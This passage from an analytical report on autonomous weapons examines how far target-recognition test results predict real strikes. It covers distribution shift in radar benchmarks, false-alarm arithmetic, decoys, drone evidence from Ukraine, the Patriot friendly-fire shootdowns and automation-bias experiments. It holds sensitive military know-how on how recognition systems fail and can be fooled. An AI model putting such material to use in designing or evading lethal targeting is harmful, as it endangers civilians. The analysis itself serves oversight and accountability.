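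People who see control as shared across an organisation would treat the page as a record of control, but the page alone could not satisfy them. The commander learns from it what the testers know, which did not happen when the contractor kept quiet about the mud. The comparison of mud and asphalt is also weak evidence that the model tracks tanks. But somebody has to understand the page and accept responsibility for what follows, and a name at the bottom does not prove that anyone has done either.

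The demanding view is harder to satisfy. The page covers what the sensors measure and part of what could go wrong, as the ICRC wants, but its only account of how the profile defines a target is a guess about gun barrels. Moyes asked states about two kinds of ignorance, and the page reduces ignorance of what else might match but hardly reduces ignorance of which characteristics produce a match. Since the ICRC asks for a reasonable degree of certainty, it might accept the page for a stretch of desert with nothing but armour in it. It should not accept the page for a road with ordinary traffic, because cranes are listed only because a tester happened to think of them, and other vehicles that match may be missing.

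## How well tests predict which objects will be struck

The operator's page for the hypothetical tank recogniser includes a forecast of about 8 correct matches and 20 wrong ones among 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles. Control based on tested performance depends on such forecasts being accurate. Predictability of force is how well users can foresee what a weapon will strike, where and when. Test results support it only if the vehicles, ground and viewing conditions in the area of use resemble those in the test. In published experiments, models that score above 95% in familiar conditions score below 35% on new ground.

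### How an area can differ from a test

Distribution shift sometimes changes only the mix of vehicles, while each vehicle looks just as it did in the test. If the area holds fewer tanks, a commander can correct the forecast with arithmetic, because the detection rate and the false alarm rate stay the same. A different mix of civilian vehicles causes more trouble, because the false alarm rate is itself an average. If vehicles of kind *k* make up a share *w*<sub>k</sub> of the civilian traffic, and the system mistakes a share *f*<sub>k</sub> of them for tanks, the overall false alarm rate is

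*f* = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> *f*<sub>k</sub>

Suppose the system mistakes 80% of pipe lorries for tanks and makes no other mistakes. If pipe lorries make up 1.25% of traffic, the false alarm rate is 1%. If they make up 3.75%, as they might on a road past a large building site, the rate is 3%, even though the model and the lorries are the same.

Shift can also change what the sensor records. Snow, dust, a lower sun or a steeper camera angle changes how every vehicle looks in the picture, so the detection rate and each *f*<sub>k</sub> change too. The new rates can't be calculated from the old results, so testers have to collect new pictures. The same is true for objects that nobody has tested, as was the case for the tracked cranes on the operator's page until a tester thought of them.

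### The grass in MSTAR

Radar recognition has the longest public record of this problem. In the standard test on MSTAR, the American benchmark from the 1990s, networks train on images of ten military vehicles taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then are tested on images of the same ten taken at 15 degrees. The vehicles stood on flat grass, and most of the public images come from a single location, so the test involves very little distribution shift.

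Shaya recounts that in 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that scores on MSTAR were misleading. Several recognition methods did well by exploiting the ground, which was the same in the training and test images. Schumacher and colleagues warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. In 2018 another team trained a network on the ground alone, and it scored over 40%. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

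Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much of a network's score comes from the ground. They divided each image into the target vehicle (*t*), its radar shadow (*s*) and the surrounding ground (*g*). They then replaced different combinations of these regions with faint noise and recorded the network's score for the correct answer. If *v* is the score when only the listed regions are visible, the contribution of the ground is

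*φ*(*g*) = ⅓[*v*(*g*) − *v*(∅)] + ⅙[*v*(*g*,*t*) − *v*(*t*)] + ⅙[*v*(*g*,*s*) − *v*(*s*)] + ⅓[*v*(*g*,*t*,*s*) − *v*(*t*,*s*)]

This is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each bracket is the gain from adding the ground to what was already visible, and the weights average those gains over every order of uncovering the three regions.

Eight networks had test accuracies between 93% and 98%, and the ground supplied between 27% and 50% of the total contribution to their classifications. A buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on the ground. That network had the highest accuracy, 98.2%, and the ground contributed 50% to its classifications, compared with 27% for the vehicle.

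Grass can help a network identify the type of vehicle in MSTAR, partly because the ratio between the vehicle's brightness and the ground's varies by type, and does so in the same way in the training and test sets. The height and moisture of vegetation affect how it reflects radar, but the public record of the collection doesn't explain why each type was imaged on its own kind of ground. When Li and colleagues evened out the ratio, the networks used the ground less, though the larger ones still used its texture.

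### New ground and new angles

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset meant to replace MSTAR. It came from the same Chinese military university as the study of the grass. Over six months, drones used radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone, on bare soil, in a city, at a factory and in woodland, at downward angles of 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees. The researchers tested ten classifiers, first on a random split of the images and then with a particular condition missing from the training data. Random guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5% of the time.

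| Difference between training and test images | Best of ten models | SARATR-X, the best on the random split |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Another radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Another polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Trained at 15 degrees, tested at 30 | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Trained at 15 degrees, tested at 45 | 45.1% | 41.2% |
| Trained at 15 degrees, tested at 60 | 21.3% | 20.5% |
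| Trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Trained on views from one sixth of the circle around the vehicle, tested on the rest | 29.0% | 26.4% |

Changes in the radar's own settings lowered the best models' scores by 7 to 12 points. Changes of ground and viewpoint lowered them far more, and Liu and colleagues report that they found no good method for handling these changes. These larger drops are also harder for an army to avoid, because it has much less control over where the enemy parks than over its own sensors.

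The ranking of the models changed as well. On the random split, SARATR-X beat a network called HDANet by 7 points, but on new ground HDANet led by 14. So a test in familiar conditions may not predict which of two models will do better elsewhere, or how well either will do.

The change of scene must explain most of the models' drop in performance on new ground. They also had fewer training images, about 20,000 compared with 68,000 for the random split, but Shaya's network, trained on the smaller set, scored 96.8% on images held back from the old scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. A network shown only the ground dropped from 75.6% to 6.9%, because what it had learned about the background was useless elsewhere.

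Hiding the ground does not solve the problem. When Shaya's network was given only the vehicles, its accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Trees and buildings can change how a vehicle appears in a radar image by hiding part of it, casting shadows on it or adding their own echoes.

None of these percentages can be used directly to forecast strikes. The models had to name one of 40 types, but if a weapon is meant to strike tanks, confusing two makes of lorry does no harm as long as it strikes neither. Accuracy in telling tanks from lorries may fall much less in a new scene than accuracy in telling lorries apart. But ATRNet-STAR's conditions were in some ways easier than those on a battlefield. The team parked the vehicles well apart, flew mostly on dry nights with little wind, and could not label some vehicles because they were too well hidden. The experiments show that tests in familiar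 conditions can badly overstate performance elsewhere, but they don't provide a number for correcting another system's results.

Shaya proposes a practical safeguard against unfamiliar viewing angles. Because the viewing angle is known, the system can compare it with the nearest angle in its training data for each type of vehicle, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A weapon searching without an analyst could hold fire instead. The check has to cover each type separately, because the network that recognised only 9% of the vehicles whose types were missing from its training data at the test angle still scored 69% on the other types, and an average would have hidden the problem. There is no equally simple way to measure differences in setting, such as those between a training ground and a village street.

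### Ten tanks and two thousand civilian vehicles

Suppose that the tests do carry over. A system recognises 95% of tanks and has a false alarm rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. If an area holds *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles, and *d* and *f* are the detection rate and the false alarm rate, then

share of matches that are wrong = *fC* / (*dT* + *fC*)

| Tanks | Civilian vehicles | False alarm rate | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share wrong |
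|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 1% | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |
| 10 | 50 | 1% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 3% | 9.5 | 60 | 86% |

The first two rows describe the same weapon, with the same test results, in a busy district and on a quiet road. Keeping the weapon out of the busy district helps more here than any likely improvement to the model. The third row shows what happens if a shift triples the false alarms. In the earlier example, fifty more pipe lorries among the 2,000 vehicles would be enough to cause that increase.

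A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage but doesn't change these shares. If a weapon in the busy district may strike three times and attacks its matches in no particular order, about two of the three strikes will be wrong.

The expected 20 wrong matches are also only an average. If each civilian vehicle had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the number would usually fall between 12 and 29. But if all the false alarms come from pipe lorries, there might be none on Sunday, when the builder's yard is closed, and 60 on Monday, when it is open.

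The table's figures also depend on the system judging each vehicle only once. A weapon that circles over a road may look at the same lorry ten times, and one false match can be enough for a strike. If each look carried an independent 1% risk of a false match, the risk over ten looks would be 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10%. Successive looks at a lorry resemble one another, so the real figure should lie between 1% and 10%. A commander who reads "1%" therefore needs to know whether the testers counted pictures or whole passes over a vehicle.

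The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.025%, or one civilian vehicle in 4,000, for only 5% of matches in the busy district to be wrong. Developers might achieve that rate, but proving that they had would be harder.

### What a test without errors proves

If the true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually ask which values of *p* would make such a clean result less likely than 5%. The answer is every value above roughly 3/*n*, which is why they call this the rule of three. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.)

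If testers show a system 300 civilian vehicles and it never takes one for a tank, they have shown only that its false alarm rate is probably below 1%. The system could still have a rate just under 1%, which would produce almost 20 wrong matches in the busy district, or two thirds of all its matches there. To show that the rate is probably below one in 4,000, the testers would need about 12,000 trials without an error.

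Those trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 pictures show 12 vehicles from 25 directions each. If the model treats all pictures of a vehicle alike, the testers have in effect run only 12 trials, and the false alarm rate could be as high as 22%. Shaya points out that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and that a random split puts them in both the training set and the test set. ATRNet-STAR's familiar test uses a random split, so its 96.4% may also be somewhat too high.

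Photographing twelve thousand different vehicles is expensive. Simulation is cheaper, but simulated radar images still differ from measured ones, so testers would have to check whether simulated results hold for real vehicles. The rule also applies only to conditions like those tested, however many trials they run, so testers who took all twelve thousand pictures in summer still wouldn't know the false alarm rate in snow.

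### Decoys and camouflage

Test statistics are calculated as if errors happened by chance, but an enemy can look for whatever makes the weapon fail and do it repeatedly. Camouflage lowers the detection rate, and decoys add false matches. If an army places 30 convincing decoys among its 10 tanks, a system that matches 95% of both will match an average of 9.5 tanks and 28.5 decoys, not counting any civilian vehicles it mistakes for tanks. A strike on a decoy may waste only ammunition, but it could also harm civilians if the decoy is near a farmhouse.

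Soldiers already adapt to sensors in this way. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), based on fieldwork with Ukrainian units, describes small groups of Russian infantry moving forward under thermal sheeting. The radar survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists camouflage among the things that change how a target reflects radar.

The think tank study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, reports that recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that the models need a continuous supply of new battlefield data because opponents keep refining their methods. Both claims are plausible, since a model that detects older decoys may still fail to detect newer ones.

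The rule of three doesn't help here, because it assumes that future trials resemble past ones, and an opponent tries to make them different. Testers can instead ask a separate team to try to fool the system. That produces a list of known weaknesses instead of an error rate, and the list goes out of date. Retraining on new examples may restore performance, but the commander then has a system that behaves differently.

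### What is known from Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use machine vision in large numbers of drones, mostly to track targets that pilots have chosen. A pilot picks an object on the screen, and the drone then steers itself into that object even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Meduza (2026), a Russian news site based abroad, machine vision had until recently worked at scale only in this way. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Because a person has chosen the target, these drones are not autonomous weapon systems in the sense used here. Their results show how well a drone can track an object, so they do not supply the field evidence on target recognition that laboratory tests lack.

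The best-known figures come from people with an interest in them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells vision modules for about $70, claims in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that preliminary results from one brigade show the hit rate rising from 20% to 80%. The CSIS study reports a similar improvement, from 10–20% to 70–80%, for drones that navigate autonomously. It relies on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with manufacturers, so it doesn't independently confirm the makers' figures. It also says that precision is not very high, since Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point.

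A large improvement is believable, because jamming used to bring down so many drones. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI guidance spread through short-range drones in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, and units would probably not keep using it if it made results worse. But these figures don't include a false alarm rate. CSIS reports that recognition now works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. The longer range helps pilots, but it doesn't measure how often the software is wrong at that distance.

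Russian claims deserve the same caution. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Russia's Tyuvik drones as striking autonomously once an operator has chosen the target, but it attributes that description to the drones' developers. Published videos are not much better as evidence. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* shows a video, released by Ukraine's Azov Brigade in April 2026, in which a red square marks a Russian truck before a drone hits it. The brigade chose which flight to publish, and it would have little reason to publish one in which the square marked a civilian vehicle.

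Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that marketing drives much of the talk about AI, and that most of Ukraine's huge store of drone footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Bondar said a model could tell a tank from a person, but telling a soldier from a civilian remained unsolved.

There is much less evidence about drones that choose their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a Ukrainian developer's claim that ten drones cut their radio links around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, and killed some of them. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. According to the article, such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check what they struck and why. A drone that explodes also tends to destroy its own record of what it matched.

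The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports for *The New York Times* that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. It would then have picked its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. The evidence varies in strength:

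- The reporters photographed Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.
- Ukrainian investigators and officers say that the drones had no antennas and that the group of about six sent no radio signals.
- Ukrainian officials also say that they examined the unencrypted code and found which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. Outsiders have to take their word for this.

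This is strong evidence that Russia is testing such weapons and fairly good evidence that this drone was one of them, but it provides no information about error rates. The drone crashed into a wall and exploded on its way to a propane tank, so even perfect test scores for recognising propane tanks would not have predicted who died. A prediction of what a weapon will strike must also account for flight and navigation. In a demonstration described by the Kyiv Independent, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it found its practice target.

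The strike also shows the limits of predictability as a safeguard. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at military recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as petrol pumps. If so, a more predictable drone would have been more likely to destroy the petrol station.

Ukraine is testing weapons in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister. In August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. President Zelenskyy has cautioned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027, Kakissis (2026) reports for the American broadcaster NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. Better evidence would need a log of every launch, including what the weapon matched and what the object turned out to be, but neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army has published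 one.

### Comparing the weapon with people

People misidentify targets too. In August 2021, American forces watched a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours, far longer than most soldiers have to identify a target. They mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. If an autonomous weapon made fewer such mistakes, its critics would have to explain why the remaining ones should rule it out.

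Kramer reports that some experts go further and argue that the law should one day require weapons to have AI, because ordinary shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they will hit. This is a good argument against firing a shell into a street, since a weapon that sometimes recognises a bus and holds fire may well be better than one that never can. But the commander might otherwise have used a piloted drone or not attacked at all, so the autonomous weapon has to be compared with what the commander would have done without it.

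The rise in Ukrainian hit rates from 20% to 80% does not establish that machines identify targets better than people. The pilots mostly missed because they lost contact or lacked flying skill, and the figures do not show whether they had identified the target correctly. Cummings's proposal to certify weapons that do better than people would need a test that gives soldiers and models the same identification task.

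A test comparing people with the model should use vehicles, traffic and weather like those in the intended area, with the same time pressure and decoys for both. It should compare false alarms at the same detection rate, since an observer who rarely reports a tank will also raise few false alarms. It also has to be large. If people have a false alarm rate of 2% and the model has one of 1%, testers need to show each about 2,300 civilian vehicles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

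Even a sound comparison of error rates can mislead if the weapon changes how armies fight. A weapon that halves the share of wrong strikes but is cheap enough to triple the number of strikes will cause 50% more wrong strikes. Copies of one model also make the same mistakes, whereas tired crews make somewhat different ones, so the weapon can have the same average error rate as the crews but many more wrong strikes on its worst day.

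A recognition test also leaves out part of what people do. A pilot who correctly identifies a tank may still notice that its crew is surrendering, or that children have gathered around it. To include these judgments, the comparison would have to use whole attacks and score the decision to strike instead of the label. It would also need a third group, people who see the model's suggestions and can reject them. Their error rate can't be calculated from those of the other two groups, because it depends on when they trust the model.

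## How operators act on what a targeting system tells them

Commanders with accurate information about a weapon's errors, and operators with a clear screen and a button that stops the attack, have control only if they use these well. That depends largely on when they believe the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output more readily than its accuracy justifies. Someone with this bias may act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

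People can also distrust a machine that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Simply teaching operators to be sceptical could therefore prevent some wrong strikes but cause others.

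### A Tornado and a Hornet

The American Patriot air defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its target profiles were written rules, but the crews who used it in Iraq in 2003 knew little about what besides the intended targets would match them.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on their screen meant that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The computer classified objects partly by flight path and partly by whether they answered an electronic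 "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met those criteria.

The crew did check by sending the signal, but they got no answer, probably because of a power failure in the Tornado's transponder that the airmen didn't know about. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. The British board of inquiry estimated that they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. The crew fired, and both airmen died. The board thought that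 if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes how batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

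US Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Hornet itself for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Central Command is right, the operators treated agreement between batteries as independent confirmation, although batteries of the same type can share a fault, much as copies of one recognition model do.

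### What the inquiries concluded

The inquiries mostly blamed the conditions the crews worked under. The British board's list of contributory factors included the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing communications, and training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the Hornet case, an Army board wanted to reprimand the battalion officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command announced no disciplinary action.

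The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) considered the Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. It would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With about 60 batteries watching the sky, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also conceded that some of the crews' skills for keeping track of aircraft had atrophied because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years.

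Hawley reports that some people in the Army knew about the classification errors from operational tests before the war, but that nobody included them in crew training. The profile's written rules did not help the crews, because nobody had told them how broad the rules were. Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because the Army had ordered the crews to trust the system and they obeyed. The case also makes the five seconds that ARI wants to guarantee before a lethal engagement look short, because by the British estimate the Tornado's attackers had one minute and still lacked the means to identify their target.

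### Identifying aircraft with advice that may be wrong

Accident reports can't show how often people accept a wrong output, because hardly anyone investigates the cases where they reject one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

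People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after the AI advised them. The share rose to 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be true, but their measure counts every change, whether the new answer was right or wrong. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

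In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. (The paper also gives 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the trials counted, including those with correct advice.)

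The cadets did much better in practice on the task, getting 77% correct against the public's 52%, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers did not show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers and took the survey three years after the public did, when far more people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful. Since about half the advice was correct, it implies that about nine in ten pieces of correct advice did not change the participant's answer. The paper's totals are roughly what we would expect if the researchers had counted every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer and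 so gave no reason to change it. The comparison on wrong advice is sounder, because the cadets were right more often at first and so had more chances to abandon a correct answer.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting tool. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that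 people can be more cautious with software than with colleagues and still trust both too much.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) showed people simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether they would shoot. Labels from recognition software made no significant difference to participants' choices in simple scenes, where they felt confident in what they saw for themselves. The results may differ in confusing scenes, where an army would most want help from such labels.

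### Explanations that only raise trust

An explanation increases control only if it makes people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose an officer reviews each match made by the invented tank recogniser from earlier, which matches 8 tanks and 20 other vehicles. The officer approves 80% of the correct matches and 40% of the wrong ones, which leads to an average of 6.4 correct strikes and 8 wrong ones. If an explanation then makes the officer trust the system more and raises both approval rates by 15 percentage points, the averages rise to 7.6 correct strikes and 11 wrong ones.

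In the Israeli study, participants who received more detailed information were as willing to approve strikes proposed by the software as those proposed by intelligence officers. The explanations therefore reduced distrust, but the reported results don't establish that anyone became better at rejecting a wrong target, so whether the explanations were useful remains unclear.

Information about testing can have the same effect. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life a good test record is a reason to trust a system. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other, so the description did not help the cadets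 recognise errors. None of these aircraft experiments displayed a confidence score for the individual aircraft, so they do not show whether operators would use a figure like 87% any better.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, mostly outside the military. It found that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best make users check the output themselves. An older review, from 2016, found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for combining a better model with a human check, because people become less likely to catch the model's remaining mistakes as it improves. The aircraft experiments, in which half the advice was wrong, may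 therefore understate the bias of people who use a system that is nearly always right.

### Practising with the system's mistakes

The cadets' low error rate suggests that the bias isn't fixed. It may depend partly on whether people see the system's advice before they judge the object themselves. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to answer before they saw any advice, which made them look at the aircraft, whereas the Patriot crew saw a missile symbol first. Software for reviewing targets could hide its label until the officer has recorded what the object appears to be, which would add a few seconds per target.

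After 2003 the US Army accepted that the Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like the two shootdowns into training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in a 2006 test of new software meant to correct the problems, Hawley's team found that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". A decade later, Hawley wrote that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

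It's hard to tell from this how much training can achieve, because the Army never tried most of what Hawley recommended. Hawley wanted to use difficult cases to teach crews when they could rely on the system and when they had to look more closely. The Defense Science Board similarly asked for simulations with "unbriefed surprises". Instructors training operators of a tank recogniser could include lorries carrying pipes in an exercise, along with a few objects that the operator's page does not mention. Operators would then practise on errors the model actually makes, though they might have to learn new ones after an update.

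The US military also withdrew its trust after the second shootdown, allowing Patriot crews to fire only with the Air Force's specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews made no further launches in that war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Hawley points out that such missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission. A rule like this therefore prevents friendly fire partly by stopping crews from intercepting real threats.

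### Approving a target and authorising a profile

The Israeli tool and the Maven system, which American forces have used against Iran, both recommend targets, and a person approves each strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes US Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Research on such tools therefore offers only an analogy to autonomous weapons.

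An officer who approves individual targets sees a picture of a specific lorry on a specific road and can disagree with the system's label. A commander who authorises a target profile in advance sees a list of target types, a map and perhaps a page of test results. When the weapon later matches a lorry to the profile, no one reviews the match. The commander never sees it and so can't accept it too readily, but can trust the test results too much when authorising the profile, and that mistake affects every strike in the attack.

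Some of the findings probably carry over to this earlier decision. If the words "extensively tested" can sway cadets who are looking at a picture of the aircraft, a certificate may well sway a commander who has nothing else to go on. Other findings do not carry over. Cadets seldom followed wrong advice, but they were comparing it with the picture. Israeli soldiers were reluctant to approve strikes that would cause heavy collateral damage, but they saw an estimate of the harm for each strike. A commander who authorises attacks on "tanks in the valley" might hesitate over one tank parked beside a clinic, but will not learn about it in time to stop the attack.

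Even a fairly careless reviewer can prevent some wrong strikes. In the invented example, the officer who approved 40% of the wrong matches prevented 12 of 20 wrong strikes. With the profile authorised in advance, all 20 would go ahead unless a limit on the number of strikes stopped the weapon first. A reviewer who approves everything produces the same result as advance authorisation. Press reports have suggested that Israeli officers spent only seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, a tool that searches for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important decision was the choice of threshold, which somebody made in advance even though a person approved each strike.

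Case-by-case approval also lets people spare a lawful target. IHL permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and Shereshevsky argues, on theoretical grounds, that armies have always left many lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons. This restraint is harder to maintain when software proposes fifty targets a day instead of a hundred a year. Authorising a target profile in advance weakens it further, because the weapon will strike whatever matches until it reaches its limits, and nobody decides whether destroying a particular tank is worth the harm.

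The Patriot's history provides the closest evidence on how operators supervise an autonomous weapon that they can stop. Hawley concludes from 35 years with the system that people are very poor at this job. They have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then work out within seconds what the machine is doing and whether it is wrong. Their main risk is errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments did not test. In Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown, the battalion officer authorised a strike without realising it.

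People may also be slow to stop an attack after they learn that something is wrong. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on US Navy jets after mistaking one of them for a Houthi cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigators' finding that the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Whatever part automation played, a stop button would not have helped much while the officer gave no order to stop.

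None of these experiments asked anyone to authorise a target profile, though such a test would be simple enough to run. Researchers could give officers a map, a traffic report and one of several operator's pages, some with a serious weakness in the small print, and ask them to set the area, the duration and the number of strikes. They could then simulate the attack and count what the weapon hits. If officers set the same limits whichever page they receive, they are not using the information on it to control the weapon.

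## How a target profile changes after the weapon is fielded

The operator's page for the invented tank recogniser describes one version of a model at one threshold. Any later change to the model, the threshold or the list of target types is an update, and it can make the page out of date. The profile can also change without an update if the weapon learns during use or the world around it changes.

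| Change | Who usually decides | What the operator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Developers, and whoever releases the new version | A new version number, with the same names for the target types |
| Adding a target type | Commanders or intelligence staff ask for it, and developers choose the examples | A new word on the list, but not the effect on older types |
| Moving the threshold | An engineer, or a commander if the design allows it | More or fewer matches, if anyone is counting |
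| Replacing a sensor, or compressing the model for a new chip | Managers of the equipment programme | A sharper picture or a faster response |
| Swapping a supplier's component | Procurement officials, sometimes politicians | Possibly nothing |
| In-use learning | Nobody decides on the particular change | Nothing, unless the weapon reports it |
| New surroundings, same model | The enemy, or civilians | Nothing on the screen, but perhaps something on the road |

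Moving the threshold changes a single number. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 in the invented system would add about one correct match and 60 wrong ones among 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles. An engineer who had heard complaints about missed tanks might still see the change as a minor correction.

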